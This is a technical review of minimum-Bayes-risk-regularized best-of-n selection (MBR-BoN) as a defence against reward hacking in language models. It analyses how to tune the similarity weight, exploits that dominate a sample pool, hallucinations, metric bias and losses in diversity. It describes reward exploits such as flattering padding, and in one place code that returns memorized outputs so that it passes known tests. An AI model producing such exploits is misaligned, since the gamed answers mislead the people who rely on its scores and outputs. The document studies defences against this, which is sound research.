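A selection rule can also produce training data. Jinnai and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimizes

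$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where π is the model in training and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more probable, relative to the original model, than the rejected one. The constant λ, which papers on DPO usually call β, was 0.1 here. A larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

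They sampled 128 answers from Mistral for each instruction in an AlpacaFarm training set. For one preference dataset they picked the preferred answers with MBR-BoN, and for the other with best-of-n, using OASST as the proxy reward model in both. The rejected answer was always the one with the lowest proxy reward, so the two datasets differ only in the preferred answers, on prompts where the two methods picked different ones. They trained a model on each dataset for three epochs with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Each trained model then answered each test instruction with a single random sample, so the scores reflect its output without any selection.

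Over three training runs per method, models trained on MBR-BoN's choices had a higher average Eurus score than models trained on the choices of best-of-n. As a check, GPT-4o rated answers to the first 300 test prompts of each dataset from 1 to 10, and its ratings gave the same ordering. It agreed with Eurus at a rate of 0.71 on AlpacaFarm and 0.75 on hh-rlhf.

The result is a little surprising, because Ichihara and colleagues found almost no difference between the selected answers themselves when they used the same proxy and reference model on AlpacaFarm's test instructions. MBR-BoN won 50.6% of those comparisons. Training might amplify a small difference. If best-of-n's choices often share a feature that OASST overrates, DPO can teach the model to produce that feature on all prompts, including those whose pools contained no exploit. A model may also learn more easily from answers that resemble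 what it already writes. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

Three runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. The published error bars show one standard error of the mean. If both methods have equal error bars and three runs each, their averages must differ by almost four standard errors to pass a standard significance test, about twice the gap at which the bars stop overlapping. The GPT-4o ratings make it less likely that the gain is specific to Eurus, but they don't rule out an effect of length, since both judges might score longer answers higher.

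### Larger pools and objective answers

None of these experiments uses more than 128 samples, and the reference models date from 2023 and 2024. Other work shows that the same kind of proxy can fail much worse in larger pools. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and chose among them with OASST. Their tasks have known correct answers, so the results don't depend on a gold reward model.

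| Task | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

These results leave a defence much more room for improvement than the AlpacaFarm comparisons do. If MBR-BoN kept accuracy near its peak on GSM8K at n = 512, it would gain nearly 8 percentage points over best-of-n, and a judge's preference for long answers could not explain the gain. Yu and colleagues tested a different defence, and there appears to be no published test of MBR-BoN on pools of this size. Success on GSM8K wouldn't guarantee success on BigBench-Hard, where even the best accuracy under plain best-of-n was so low that the typical answers may well have been wrong.

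A good result at n = 128 can't be extrapolated to larger pools either. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If scores are normally distributed, reward hacking can occur when the scores of incorrect answers have a large variance, even if correct answers score higher on average, because the wider spread matters more as the pool grows. The paper derives a warning sign for oversampling that can be computed from the reward scores alone. A similar check on the AlpacaFarm and hh-rlhf pools might help identify the prompts on which best-of-n was already past its peak at n = 128. However, the paper's early-stopping method assumes that reward scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and answers to open-ended requests don't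 divide cleanly into those two groups.

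## How strong the similarity term must be

No single value of β suits every reward model, because β converts similarity into reward and reward models use very different scales. Jinnai et al. and Ichihara et al. therefore tuned β for each proxy and dataset, keeping the value that gave the highest gold reward on development prompts. The table lists the values Ichihara et al. chose, followed by the range in the original MBR-BoN paper, where 0.05 to 2.0 covers both SHP models.

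| Prompts | OASST | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | PairRM | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Harmlessness | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 5.0 |
| Helpfulness | 15 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5 |
| All three, original paper | 20 | 0.05–2.0 | 0.05–2.0 | – | – |

Both searches stopped at 20, so wherever the table shows 20, the best β may be higher. The β values for PairRM are at opposite ends of the range, yet MBR-BoN's win rates with PairRM were all between 50.0% and 50.7%. PairRM's scores may be spread so widely that even β = 20 seldom changes the choice. Ichihara and colleagues suspected a similar problem with their length regularizer and tested it on PairRM with β up to 5,000. Testing MBR-BoN over the same range would show whether similarity can improve on PairRM's choices.

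### Converting between reward scales

The gap between OASST and the SHP models probably has a lot to do with the different scales of their scores. According to the model card *SteamSHP-Large*, SHP-Large's score is a probability that almost always lies between 0.8 and 1.0. OASST's score is the network's raw output, according to OpenAssistant's model card *reward model deberta v3 large v2*, and has no fixed limits.

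Suppose one answer's mean similarity is 0.1 higher than another's. With SHP-Large and β = 0.5, this difference is equivalent to 0.05 in reward, a quarter of the usual range of 0.2. With OASST and β = 20, it is equivalent to 2 points. If OASST's scores for a prompt typically span 8 points (an assumed figure), that is also a quarter of the range, so the two settings favour typical answers equally strongly even though one β is 40 times the other.

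Multiplying β by a constant compensates for a change of reward scale only if one scale is a stretched or shifted version of the other. Replacing a probability with its log odds can change what MBR-BoN returns, although it doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. For example, three answers might have SHP-Large scores of 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99. At β = 0.5, a similarity advantage of 0.1 lets the second answer overtake the third, which leads by 0.04, but doesn't let the first overtake the second, which leads by 0.15. In log odds the scores are 1.39, 2.94 and 4.60, so the two leads are nearly equal, and a β of 17 reverses both. A probability scale therefore gives similarity most of its influence among the highest-scoring answers. That is useful if the reward model's scores are least informative there, but it is a side effect of the units rather than the user's choice.

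### The trade-off curve

For AlpacaFarm, Jinnai and colleagues plot the average proxy reward of the chosen answers against their average mean similarity as β varies. They conclude that β effectively controls the balance between the two. This is bound to happen. Suppose that raising β from β₁ to β₂ changes the choice on one prompt, losing an amount r of proxy reward and gaining an amount s of mean similarity. Each answer wins at its own β, so

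$$\beta_1 s \;\le\; r \;\le\; \beta_2 s.$$

Since β₂ is larger than β₁, neither r nor s can be negative. Increasing β therefore never lowers the chosen answer's similarity or raises its proxy reward. Near any given β, each additional unit of similarity reduces the proxy reward by about β units.

Some answers cannot be selected at any β. In an earlier example, an exploit had a proxy reward of 1.6 and a mean similarity of 0.44, the best ordinary answer had 1.0 and 0.50, and a conventional answer had 0.8 and 0.74. The choice switches from the exploit to the conventional answer at β = 0.8/0.30, or about 2.7. The best ordinary answer would need a β above 10 to beat the exploit and below 0.83 to beat the conventional answer, so no β selects it.

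The curve also doesn't plot gold reward. It shows how much proxy reward is lost as similarity increases, but finding where true quality peaks requires other information.

### Better proxies need a smaller β

To see how the best β depends on the proxy's quality, one should keep the same proxy so that its scale doesn't change. Jinnai and colleagues did this by keeping SHP-Large as the proxy and changing the judge. The best β was close to 0 when the judge was SHP-XL, which has a rank correlation of 0.66 with SHP-Large. It was between 0.1 and 1.0 when the judge was OASST or PairRM, which have correlations of 0.29 and 0.20. These are peaks on the test prompts, not tuned values.

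Comparing different proxies would give the opposite impression. On AlpacaFarm, OASST had both the highest correlation with Eurus and by far the largest β of the three proxies in that paper.

Ichihara and colleagues' tuned values of β can also be compared across prompts, with the proxy and judge fixed. For SHP-Large, β rises from 0.05 to 0.5 to 1.0 as the correlation with Eurus falls from 0.38 to 0.29 to 0.09. SHP-XL shows the same pattern. RM-Mistral-7B doesn't, with β at 0.1, 5.0 and 0.5 for correlations of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.75. Its win rate was 49.9% in all three cases, so those values of β probably reflect chance more than how strong the similarity term needed to be.

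A simple model separates scale from quality. Suppose that gold reward G, proxy reward R and mean similarity U follow a joint normal distribution within each pool. The best rule then picks the answer with the highest expected gold reward given R and U. This expectation is a weighted sum of the two, so when the proxy deserves a positive weight, the best rule is MBR-BoN with

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_U}\cdot\frac{\rho_{GU}-\rho_{GR}\,\rho_{RU}}{\rho_{GR}-\rho_{GU}\,\rho_{RU}},$$

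where σ is a standard deviation within the pool and ρ a correlation. The ratio of standard deviations converts the units, and the other fraction compares what similarity and the proxy each add.

If mean similarity has a correlation of 0.2 with gold reward and none with proxy reward, the second fraction is 0.5 when the proxy's correlation with gold reward is 0.4, and 2 when it is 0.1. The fraction falls to zero when ρ_GU equals ρ_GR·ρ_RU, which means that similarity adds no information about quality beyond what the proxy provides. This may have happened when SHP-Large was the proxy and SHP-XL was the gold reward model.

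The tuned values for SHP-Large also imply that a single β would be a poor compromise for a system that receives many kinds of request. The helpfulness and harmlessness halves of hh-rlhf need values of β that differ twentyfold with this proxy, and real users' prompts don't come labelled as one or the other. Going by the model card, a similarity gap of 0.3 counts for as much as 7.5% of the usual range of scores at β = 0.05. At β = 1.0 it counts for more than the whole range, so mean similarity can outweigh almost any difference in SHP-Large's scores.

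### Whether ten development prompts suffice

Both papers tuned β on 1,000 prompts per dataset. Jinnai and colleagues later reduced the number to as few as ten. The scores stayed relatively consistent, and MBR-BoN still beat best-of-n.

Ten prompts are enough to reject a very bad β. An extremely large β would turn MBR-BoN into MBR decoding, which won only 6.1% of comparisons with best-of-n on the helpfulness prompts with RM-Mistral-7B. Ignoring ties, the chance that MBR decoding would win at least half of ten such comparisons is about 1 in 6,000.

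Ten prompts are too few to measure a small gain. If the two methods gave different answers on every prompt, a win rate over ten prompts would have a standard error of 16 percentage points. For a true win rate of 52% to be two standard errors above 50%, the test would need about 2,500 prompts, or about 625 if the methods agreed on three quarters of them. The largest gain in either paper, a 62.2% win rate with SHP-Large on harmlessness, would need about 67 prompts, or 17 with the same proportion of ties. Ten prompts can therefore be enough to choose β if a wide range of values does about equally well. Ichihara and colleagues' plots suggest that the range is fairly wide, but its position still depends on the proxy.

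Choosing β is harder when exploits are rare. If a severe exploit decides the outcome on 2% of prompts, a set of ten development prompts has an 82% chance of including no such case, and a set of a hundred has a 13% chance. A developer with such a set would see the drawbacks of a large β but none of the protection, and would choose too small a value. The success with ten prompts is therefore better evidence of ordinary gains in quality than of protection against rare failures.

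### Pools smaller or larger than 128

Jinnai and colleagues tuned β at n = 128 and reused that value for smaller pools. Reusing it is correct in the normal model, because the formula for β doesn't include n. They also report that plots of performance against β look similar at smaller n.

When the reward model can be exploited, β should depend on n. A small pool is less likely to contain an extreme error, so it needs less protection, and its mean similarities are usually a less reliable guide to what the model typically writes. If a β chosen at n = 128 is wrong for a pool of 8, it is therefore probably too large, and the published results for small pools would slightly understate how well MBR-BoN performs.

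Above 128 the risk is reversed. The errors have no upper limit, so the largest one tends to grow with the pool, and a fixed β eventually becomes too weak to offset it. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the answers were worthless, β = 2 blocks them in about 98% of pools of 128 but in almost no pools of 50,000. Tuning at 128 would not reveal this, so anyone who enlarges the pool should tune β again at the new size.

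### Spending the gold scores on n instead

Tuning β requires gold scores, and a developer who has them could use them to choose n instead, which is no more work. Going through a pool of 128 answers in sampling order, best-of-n changes its choice only when an answer outscores all the earlier ones. Counting the first answer, this happens about 5.4 times on average, so about 5.4 gold scores per prompt are enough to compare every n from 1 to 128. Tuning β likewise requires gold scores only for answers that win at some value of β.

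Both papers compare a tuned MBR-BoN with best-of-n at the same n, so only MBR-BoN is tuned on the development prompts. This matters most when n is past the point where best-of-n performs best. With SHP-Large on the harmlessness prompts, a random answer beat best-of-128 on 52.7% of prompts, so setting n to 1 would have gained 2.7 points with less than 1% of the samples. The best n might have gained more. MBR-BoN gained 12.2 points over best-of-128, but its gain over best-of-n at the best n is unknown.

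In the early draft of their paper, Jinnai and colleagues object that reducing n also gives up some of the improvement, whereas regularization still searches the whole pool. They are right when similarity can separate good answers in the pool from exploits. When similarity can't separate them, a smaller pool limits the damage with less computation. Since n and β can be tuned together, a fair test would tune n for best-of-n and both n and β for MBR-BoN on the same prompts.

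The experiments also leave out the obvious alternative of using Eurus itself to select answers for users. Eurus is a public model, so a developer who can run it on the development prompts can also run it on users' requests. Tuning β is more useful when gold scores are too expensive to collect for every request, as with human ratings. A developer might then realistically have scores for only a few dozen prompts, so it matters in practice how well β can be tuned on so few.

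### Setting β without gold scores

Ichihara and colleagues call an automatic method for choosing β a promising direction for further research. The difficulty is that, according to Jinnai and colleagues, the best β seems to depend mainly on how closely the proxy agrees with the gold reward, which nobody can measure without gold scores. Differences in scale are easier to handle. A developer can subtract the pool's average from each proxy reward and divide by the pool's standard deviation, then do the same with mean similarity. A weight w on these standardized scores is equivalent to

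$$\beta = w\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_U},$$

which changes with each prompt and no longer depends on the reward model's units. The weight still has to reflect how good the proxy is.

Standardizing also limits the effect of an extreme score. Suppose the exploits in a pool all have the same proxy reward and mean similarity, and the ordinary answers are also identical to one another on both measures. If the exploits have higher rewards and lower similarity, any w above 1 blocks them, however large their lead in reward. In the earlier pool of five, the β required on the original scales tripled when the number of exploits rose from one to two. With standardized scores, the required weight stays the same because the standard deviations adjust. Real answers vary within each group, so the threshold would not be exactly 1.

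However, standardization gives similarity the same influence even on prompts where it carries hardly any information. If mean similarities in a pool have a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same w corresponds to a β ten times as large, and trivial differences in wording can outweigh real differences in reward. A weight above 1 is also much too high when the proxy is good. If the proxy's correlation with gold reward is 0.75 and the assumptions about similarity are the same as before, the best weight under the normal model is 0.2/0.75, or about 0.27. A developer without gold scores cannot tell from the formula whether a given prompt calls for the smaller weight or the larger one.

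## When the bad answers are common in the pool

No value of β blocks exploits that make up most of the pool and resemble one another. Neither Jinnai and colleagues nor Ichihara and colleagues varied the share of exploits, so the evidence on how the methods perform as bad answers become common comes from related problems. Researchers have tested MBR decoding on translation models that often fail to translate, and on language models that hallucinate, producing fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the source text.

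### Untranslated copies

A translation model sometimes returns the source sentence untranslated, especially if its training data contained such copies. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, expected MBR decoding to reject these copies, because a copy can be highly probable yet differ from the other probable outputs. They turned between 0.1% and 50% of the training examples into copies, then compared beam search with MBR decoding over 100 samples. They measured similarity with chrF, which counts shared character sequences.

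With few copies in the training data, beam search and MBR decoding did about equally well. When copies made up between 5% and 25% of the examples, MBR decoding did much better, scoring more than 10 BLEU points higher on Arabic-to-German translation. With about 10% copies in the training data, roughly half of beam search's outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10% of MBR decoding's.

Müller and Sennrich don't name the share of copies at which the method fails, but the earlier break-even formula suggests it is not far above 25%. Copies of the same Arabic sentence are identical to each other and have almost no characters in common with a German translation. If two sampled translations have an average similarity of 0.4 (a guess), copies become the most typical outputs once they make up 0.4/(0.4 + 1), or 29%, of the pool. The model probably copies some sentences more often than others,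 so MBR decoding would start to fail on those sentences while the average share of copies is still below 29%.

They also trained a German–English model on medical texts and tested it on software manuals, law, the Koran and film subtitles. MBR decoding beat beam search in two of these four domains and returned fewer hallucinations. But an output counted as a hallucination only if it had almost no characters in common with the correct translation. Such an output is an outlier unless much of the pool is equally strange, so the result is little evidence of how MBR handles subtler errors, such as a missing "not".

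### Hallucinations

A hallucination is an error by the reference model, while a reward exploit takes advantage of an error in the reward model. A hallucination does no harm under best-of-n if the reward model gives it a low score, and a padded answer can be an exploit even if it contains no false statements. Studies of hallucination can show whether bad answers have low mean similarity, but not whether that disadvantage would outweigh a high proxy reward.

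*Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses to draft interpretations of regulations. The system measures similarity as a weighted sum of embedding similarity and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. The idea is that true answers resemble one another more than hallucinations do. Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues first tested the system on public benchmarks, with pools of eight answers, half from Llama-3.3-70B and half from Gemini-2.0-Flash.

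| Method | TruthfulQA, true and informative | Legal classification, accuracy | Legal rule application, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next token each time (greedy decoding) | 69.5% | 35.1% | 44.4% |
| A language model picks the most consistent answer | 76.5% | 39.2% | 49.3% |
| Highest mean similarity | 80.3% | 54.2% | 53.5% |
| Closest to the known correct answer | 81.5% | 69.7% | 59.0% |

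The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because its 817 questions are meant to elicit common misconceptions, which several samples could easily share. But the scores don't show how often most samples in a pool shared a misconception. The small gap between the last two rows may also be misleading, because "closest" for TruthfulQA means the best character-by-character match, which can miss a correct answer that is worded differently.

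Choosing by similarity often failed in legal classification, where the comparison is exact. On average, the pool contained a correct answer in 69.7% of cases, but the method returned one in only 54.2%, so it missed about 22% of the cases where a correct answer was available.

In the deployed system, four language models each write four drafts at different temperature settings, which control the randomness of sampling. The system returns no draft if the highest mean similarity is below 0.8. In a blind comparison, two legal experts preferred its draft to one written by lawyers in 30 of 37 cases, counting only cases on which both experts agreed. The format also put the lawyers at a disadvantage. They define a term once per document, but the experts saw isolated passages and marked them down for missing definitions.

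One type of error, references without a citation, was more common in the system's drafts (25.2%) than in the lawyers' (12.4%). Fang and colleagues explain that many of these were figures that the source implied but didn't state. If most of the 16 drafts contain such a figure, choosing by similarity will keep it.

### Errors that most samples share

Fang and colleagues also calculate how often bad answers would dominate a pool. In their model, a language model's error rate varies from prompt to prompt, and a correlation ρ measures how much. At ρ = 0, the rate is the same for every prompt. At higher values, errors concentrate on some prompts, where most samples are wrong. Suppose four models write four answers each, with an average error rate of 10%. The chance that at least 70% of the pool is wrong is then about one in 100 million for ρ = 0 and one in 10,000 for ρ = 0.5.

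These figures depend on the assumption that different models err on different prompts, but best-of-n normally samples from one reference model. If one model writes all 16 answers, at least 70% of them are wrong on about 4% of prompts (by the same formula, with ρ = 0.5), and a larger pool wouldn't correct these errors.

Majority voting on mathematics and science questions shows this effect in practice. The method, called self-consistency, samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. It is MBR decoding with a similarity of 1 between solutions that reach the same answer and 0 between all others. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among 64 samples is right only about 5% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for the small language models it tested, voting among 64 samples was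 less accurate than a single sample on most of the hard science problems.

Developers cannot reliably detect such prompts by checking how strongly a few samples agree. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested agreement and the model's uncertainty about individual tokens, and neither predicted where voting would help. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) did find that stronger agreement went with a more accurate majority answer in all twelve test settings, but the rank correlation never exceeded 0.6. A high threshold for agreement, like the one at Meta, would still let through many shared errors.

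### A second signal that checks the source

In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) combined similarity with another score, as MBR-BoN does. They took a summary's mean similarity to other summaries and the score of an automatic checker that compares the summary with the source article. They standardized both scores and gave similarity three times the weight of the checker. They measured similarity with MENLI, which uses a model that predicts whether one text supports or contradicts another.

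The table shows results for news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The selection used the checker FENICE, and the scores come from a different checker, FIZZ. The first two rows are averages over three older summarization models.

| Source of the summaries | No selection | FENICE alone | FENICE and similarity | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, random sampling | 39.4 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 47.3 |
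| Older models, beam search for varied outputs | 68.4 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3 | 25.0 | 31.1 | 28.5 | 24.7 |

Similarity helped on its own when random sampling from the older models produced many poor summaries, but not in the other two cases. Adding it to FENICE lowered the FIZZ score every time, though FIZZ may be biased towards FENICE's choices because the two checkers work in similar ways. MENLI scores show the opposite, but they are also biased, towards similarity, because MENLI was used to select the summaries.

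Human annotators rated the factual accuracy of summaries of 50 articles on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.79 without selection, 4.74 with similarity alone and 4.87 with FENICE and similarity. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The ratings give no evidence that similarity alone makes a competent model's summaries more accurate.

### Bias in the similarity measure

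Mean similarity is a score that MBR decoding maximizes, so the method also selects for errors in the similarity measure. Müller and Sennrich found that the measure affected the length of translations. From Azerbaijani to English, the correct translations averaged 15.5 tokens. MBR decoding averaged 13.0 with a version of chrF that mainly penalizes superfluous text, and 16.9 with one that mainly penalizes missing text. It also overused common words, though less than beam search did. A rare word appears in few samples, so it adds little to a translation's mean similarity. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, likewise found that the method's behaviour depends mainly on the measure and much less on the task.

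Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, call the problem a form of reward hacking. They generated 128 translations of each passage with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various metrics to choose among them. When MBR decoding used the neural metric MetricX, the average MetricX error score fell from 1.58 under greedy decoding to 0.66. XCOMET-XXL, another neural metric, which was not used to choose these translations, also scored them higher than the greedy ones, at 85.5 against 82.3.

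Human raters, however, found no general improvement over greedy decoding from any single metric. They marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and rated the Chinese-to-English translations selected with MetricX as significantly worse. In one example, a seller says that an item hasn't shipped yet, but MBR decoding with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL selected a fluent translation that said the item was out of stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the way MetricX compares texts is partly responsible. It scores a translation against the other translations and not against the source, so it favours a fluent hallucination that many samples share.

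The evidence for MBR-BoN may be unreliable for the same reason, since it comes mostly from Eurus and other automatic judges. XCOMET-XXL was also a separate judge, yet its scores showed an improvement that people didn't see. The GPT-4o ratings in the fine-tuning experiment have the same weakness.

Combining metrics worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 translations under each of several metrics and picked the one with the best average rank. In the human ratings, the most successful combination was significantly better than greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues attribute this to the metrics' different biases, since a translation that one metric overrates scores badly on another. The same reasoning supports MBR-BoN over MBR decoding if the reward model and the embedding model make different mistakes. If both scored longer answers higher, for example, the two biases would reinforce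 each other.

### Exploits that embeddings cannot see

Even a rare exploit escapes the similarity term if its embedding is close to those of the other answers in the pool. Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, and all the answers respond to the same prompt. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) illustrates this with short biographies of researchers. Biographies by models that recognized the person had an average embedding similarity of 0.88 to the correct one. The average was still 0.80 for models that didn't, because an invented career in the right field uses much the same vocabulary. The two distributions overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

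If ordinary answers in a pool had a similarity of 0.88 to one another and 0.80 to exploits, the gap would be 0.08 instead of the 0.5 in the earlier example. With exploits at 10% of the pool and a lead of 0.6 in proxy reward, β would have to exceed 9.4 instead of 1.5. The biographies may exaggerate the difficulty, since part of the overlap could come from differences between the people described, which are absent within a single pool.

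*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that on HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated and correct answers, plain cosine similarity ranks a random correct answer above a random hallucinated one 94.1% of the time. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that embedding-based detection, also tested on HaluEval, flagged 100% of the correct answers as hallucinated. Both results can be true because the ranking score covers all possible thresholds, while the false-alarm rate depends on the one chosen. A threshold strict enough to catch subtle errors can also flag every correct answer. Neither figure measures similarity to a pool of other answers.

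*Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) compares samples with one another, and finds that embeddings detect hallucinations as well as slower models that judge whether one answer implies another. But the method measures the spread of the whole pool, which is wide when the model is unsure. This can flag a doubtful prompt without identifying the bad answer.

Reward exploits may be harder to detect by mean similarity than hallucinations. Flattering padding, as in the earlier example, may raise an answer's mean similarity if it consists of stock phrases that other answers also contain. A program that returns memorized outputs for the known test cases can share function names and comments with one that solves the task. There appears to be no published test of mean similarity on flattery, padding or code that games its tests. It would be simple to add answers of each kind to ordinary pools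 and check where they rank.

### Models already trained on the proxy

Up to this point, exploits have been common only by accident, because the reference model happens to make the same error often. Fine-tuning on a reward model makes them common systematically. With a weight of λ on the usual KL penalty, the exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If exploits start with a share p and score D points higher than all other answers, their new share p′ satisfies

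$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{D/\lambda}.$$

Suppose exploits start at 1% of answers and score 1 point higher than other answers. Training raises their share to 7% at λ = 0.5, 22% at λ = 0.3 and 60% at λ = 0.2. At 60% they are the typical answers, so the similarity term favours them. Real training doesn't reach the exact solution, and it may not find an exploit that the original model almost never produces. When it does find one, it may also make the exploits more uniform, so that they become typical at a lower share.

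The experiments with Mistral-7B-SFT and Dolly avoid this problem, because neither model had been fine-tuned on the proxy. No published study seems to have tested MBR-BoN on a model that was fine-tuned that way.

The closest evidence concerns other kinds of training. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) compares ways of training a model on its own outputs and measures how often its samples agree on a wrong answer. As agreement increased from just over 60% to its highest level, the majority answer's accuracy rose from 60% to 89% with the paper's own method, but fell from 53% to 43% with a baseline called FwdKL. Training can therefore make strong agreement a sign of a wrong answer instead of a correct one.

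One possible remedy is to compare the candidates with a different pool. Soetedjo and colleagues already choose from one set of summaries and measure similarity against another. A developer could likewise take candidates from the fine-tuned model and measure their similarity to answers from the same model before fine-tuning, of which only 1% are exploits. This would require a second set of samples for every prompt and would also penalize any real improvements from fine-tuning.

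## What a preference for typical answers costs in diversity

The similarity term makes every unusual answer in the pool less likely to be selected, including the good ones. As a result, people who send the same request repeatedly get less varied answers, and users rarely see valid answers of less common kinds. An exceptionally good answer can also lose because nothing else in the pool resembles it, although finding such answers is the main reason to sample a large pool. The MBR-BoN paper reports rewards and win rates but apparently no measure of diversity, so one has to estimate these effects from the formula and related work.

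### Rare excellence looks like a rare exploit

MBR-BoN uses only two numbers for each answer, its proxy reward and its mean similarity. The exploit in the earlier pool of five had a reward of 1.6 and a mean similarity of 0.44. Suppose that on another prompt a brilliant answer has the same two numbers, and the ordinary answers it competes with score the same as those in the earlier pool. Its total equals the exploit's at every β, so any β that blocks the exploit also blocks the brilliant answer. Any other formula that used only these two numbers would have the same problem.

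Such a rule can only choose what is better on average. Suppose the best ordinary answer is worth 1.0, the brilliant answer 1.6, and the exploit 0. If a share q of the answers with this profile are brilliant, picking one is worth 1.6q on average, which beats the ordinary answer only when q is above 62.5%. Tuning β on development prompts in effect estimates q, and the estimate can be badly wrong for prompts with a different mix of brilliant answers and exploits.

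If 1% of a model's answers are brilliant, 72% of pools of 128 contain at least one, the same share as for an exploit that appears in 1% of answers. Best-of-n with an accurate reward model selects a brilliant answer whenever the pool contains one, but MBR decoding almost never does, however large the pool. This is consistent with MBR decoding's very low win rates with the most accurate proxy.

For MBR-BoN, one can express the loss in samples. Assume a perfect reward model, and let quality and mean similarity be independent and normally distributed within the pool. If σ_R and σ_U are their standard deviations, MBR-BoN achieves a fraction

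$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}, \qquad w=\frac{\beta\,\sigma_U}{\sigma_R},$$

of best-of-n's improvement over a random answer. At w = 0.5 this is 89%, so a pool of 128 does only as well as best-of-n with about 60 samples. At w = 1 it is 71%, and best-of-n would need only about 19 samples to match it.

*Score × Decoder* (2026) reports a similar effect with voting. It compares prompts that ask language models to check their own answers. With a base model, one prompt ranked the answers better than a simpler prompt did, mainly at the top. When the scores were used as weights in a vote, accuracy was at most 75.8%, no better than with the simpler prompt. Best-of-n benefits from a more accurate top rank, but a vote loses most of that benefit because it adds up scores over the whole pool.

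### A prompt with two valid kinds of answer

Suppose that someone asks for a weekend activity, and the reference model suggests a museum 60% of the time and a hike 40% of the time. Both are good suggestions. As in the earlier examples, similarity is 0.8 within a kind and 0.3 between kinds. In a pool with six museum answers and four hikes, the mean similarities are

$$\frac{1+5(0.8)+4(0.3)}{10}=0.62 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+3(0.8)+6(0.3)}{10}=0.52,$$

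so MBR decoding suggests a museum. It suggests a hike only when chance gives hikes the majority, which happens in 32% of pools of five and about 1% of pools of 128. Two people who ask independently get the same kind of suggestion 52% of the time under random sampling, but 98% of the time under MBR decoding with 128 samples.

Best-of-n doesn't have this problem if the reward model scores both kinds equally. With 60 museum answers and 40 hikes, it picks a hike 40% of the time. MBR-BoN lies in between. Museum answers have a lead of 0.10 in mean similarity, so at β = 4 the best hike has to outscore the best museum answer by 0.4. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a hike wins only 19% of the time. Real reward models rarely score different kinds equally, so best-of-n can also reduce variety, and the similarity term may either add to that bias or offset it.

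The pool may also contain a compromise, such as a plan with a short hike and a quick museum visit. If it has a similarity of 0.65 to each of the other ten answers, its mean similarity is 0.68, compared with 0.62 for a museum answer and 0.53 for a hike. MBR decoding therefore returns the compromise, which is a poor suggestion for someone with only one free afternoon. The reward term can help. If the compromise's reward is 0.3 below that of the best museum answer, MBR-BoN ranks the compromise higher only when β is above about 5.

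Suppose a share q of the answers in a large pool belongs to the larger kind. MBR decoding then picks a compromise if its similarity to the other answers exceeds 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q). This threshold is 0.75 when the split is 90 to 10 and 0.55 when it is even, so compromises are most likely to win on prompts where the model's answers are most evenly divided.

### Keeping the kinds apart

To measure this problem, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 pools with about 350,000 answers in total. The prompts were 2,000 conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues, and 1,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For every prompt, OLMo 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, wrote 25 replies for each of four communicative purposes (such as asking or promising), six emotions, or four formats (sentence, paragraph, list and table).

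The answer MBR decoding chose was the most central of its kind less than half the time. The full rankings agreed even less, since ranking the answers within a kind by similarity to the whole pool and by similarity to that kind alone gave a rank correlation of only 0.08 or 0.14, depending on the similarity measure. All kinds were equally common in these pools, which favours compromises most, so the problem is probably milder when one kind dominates.

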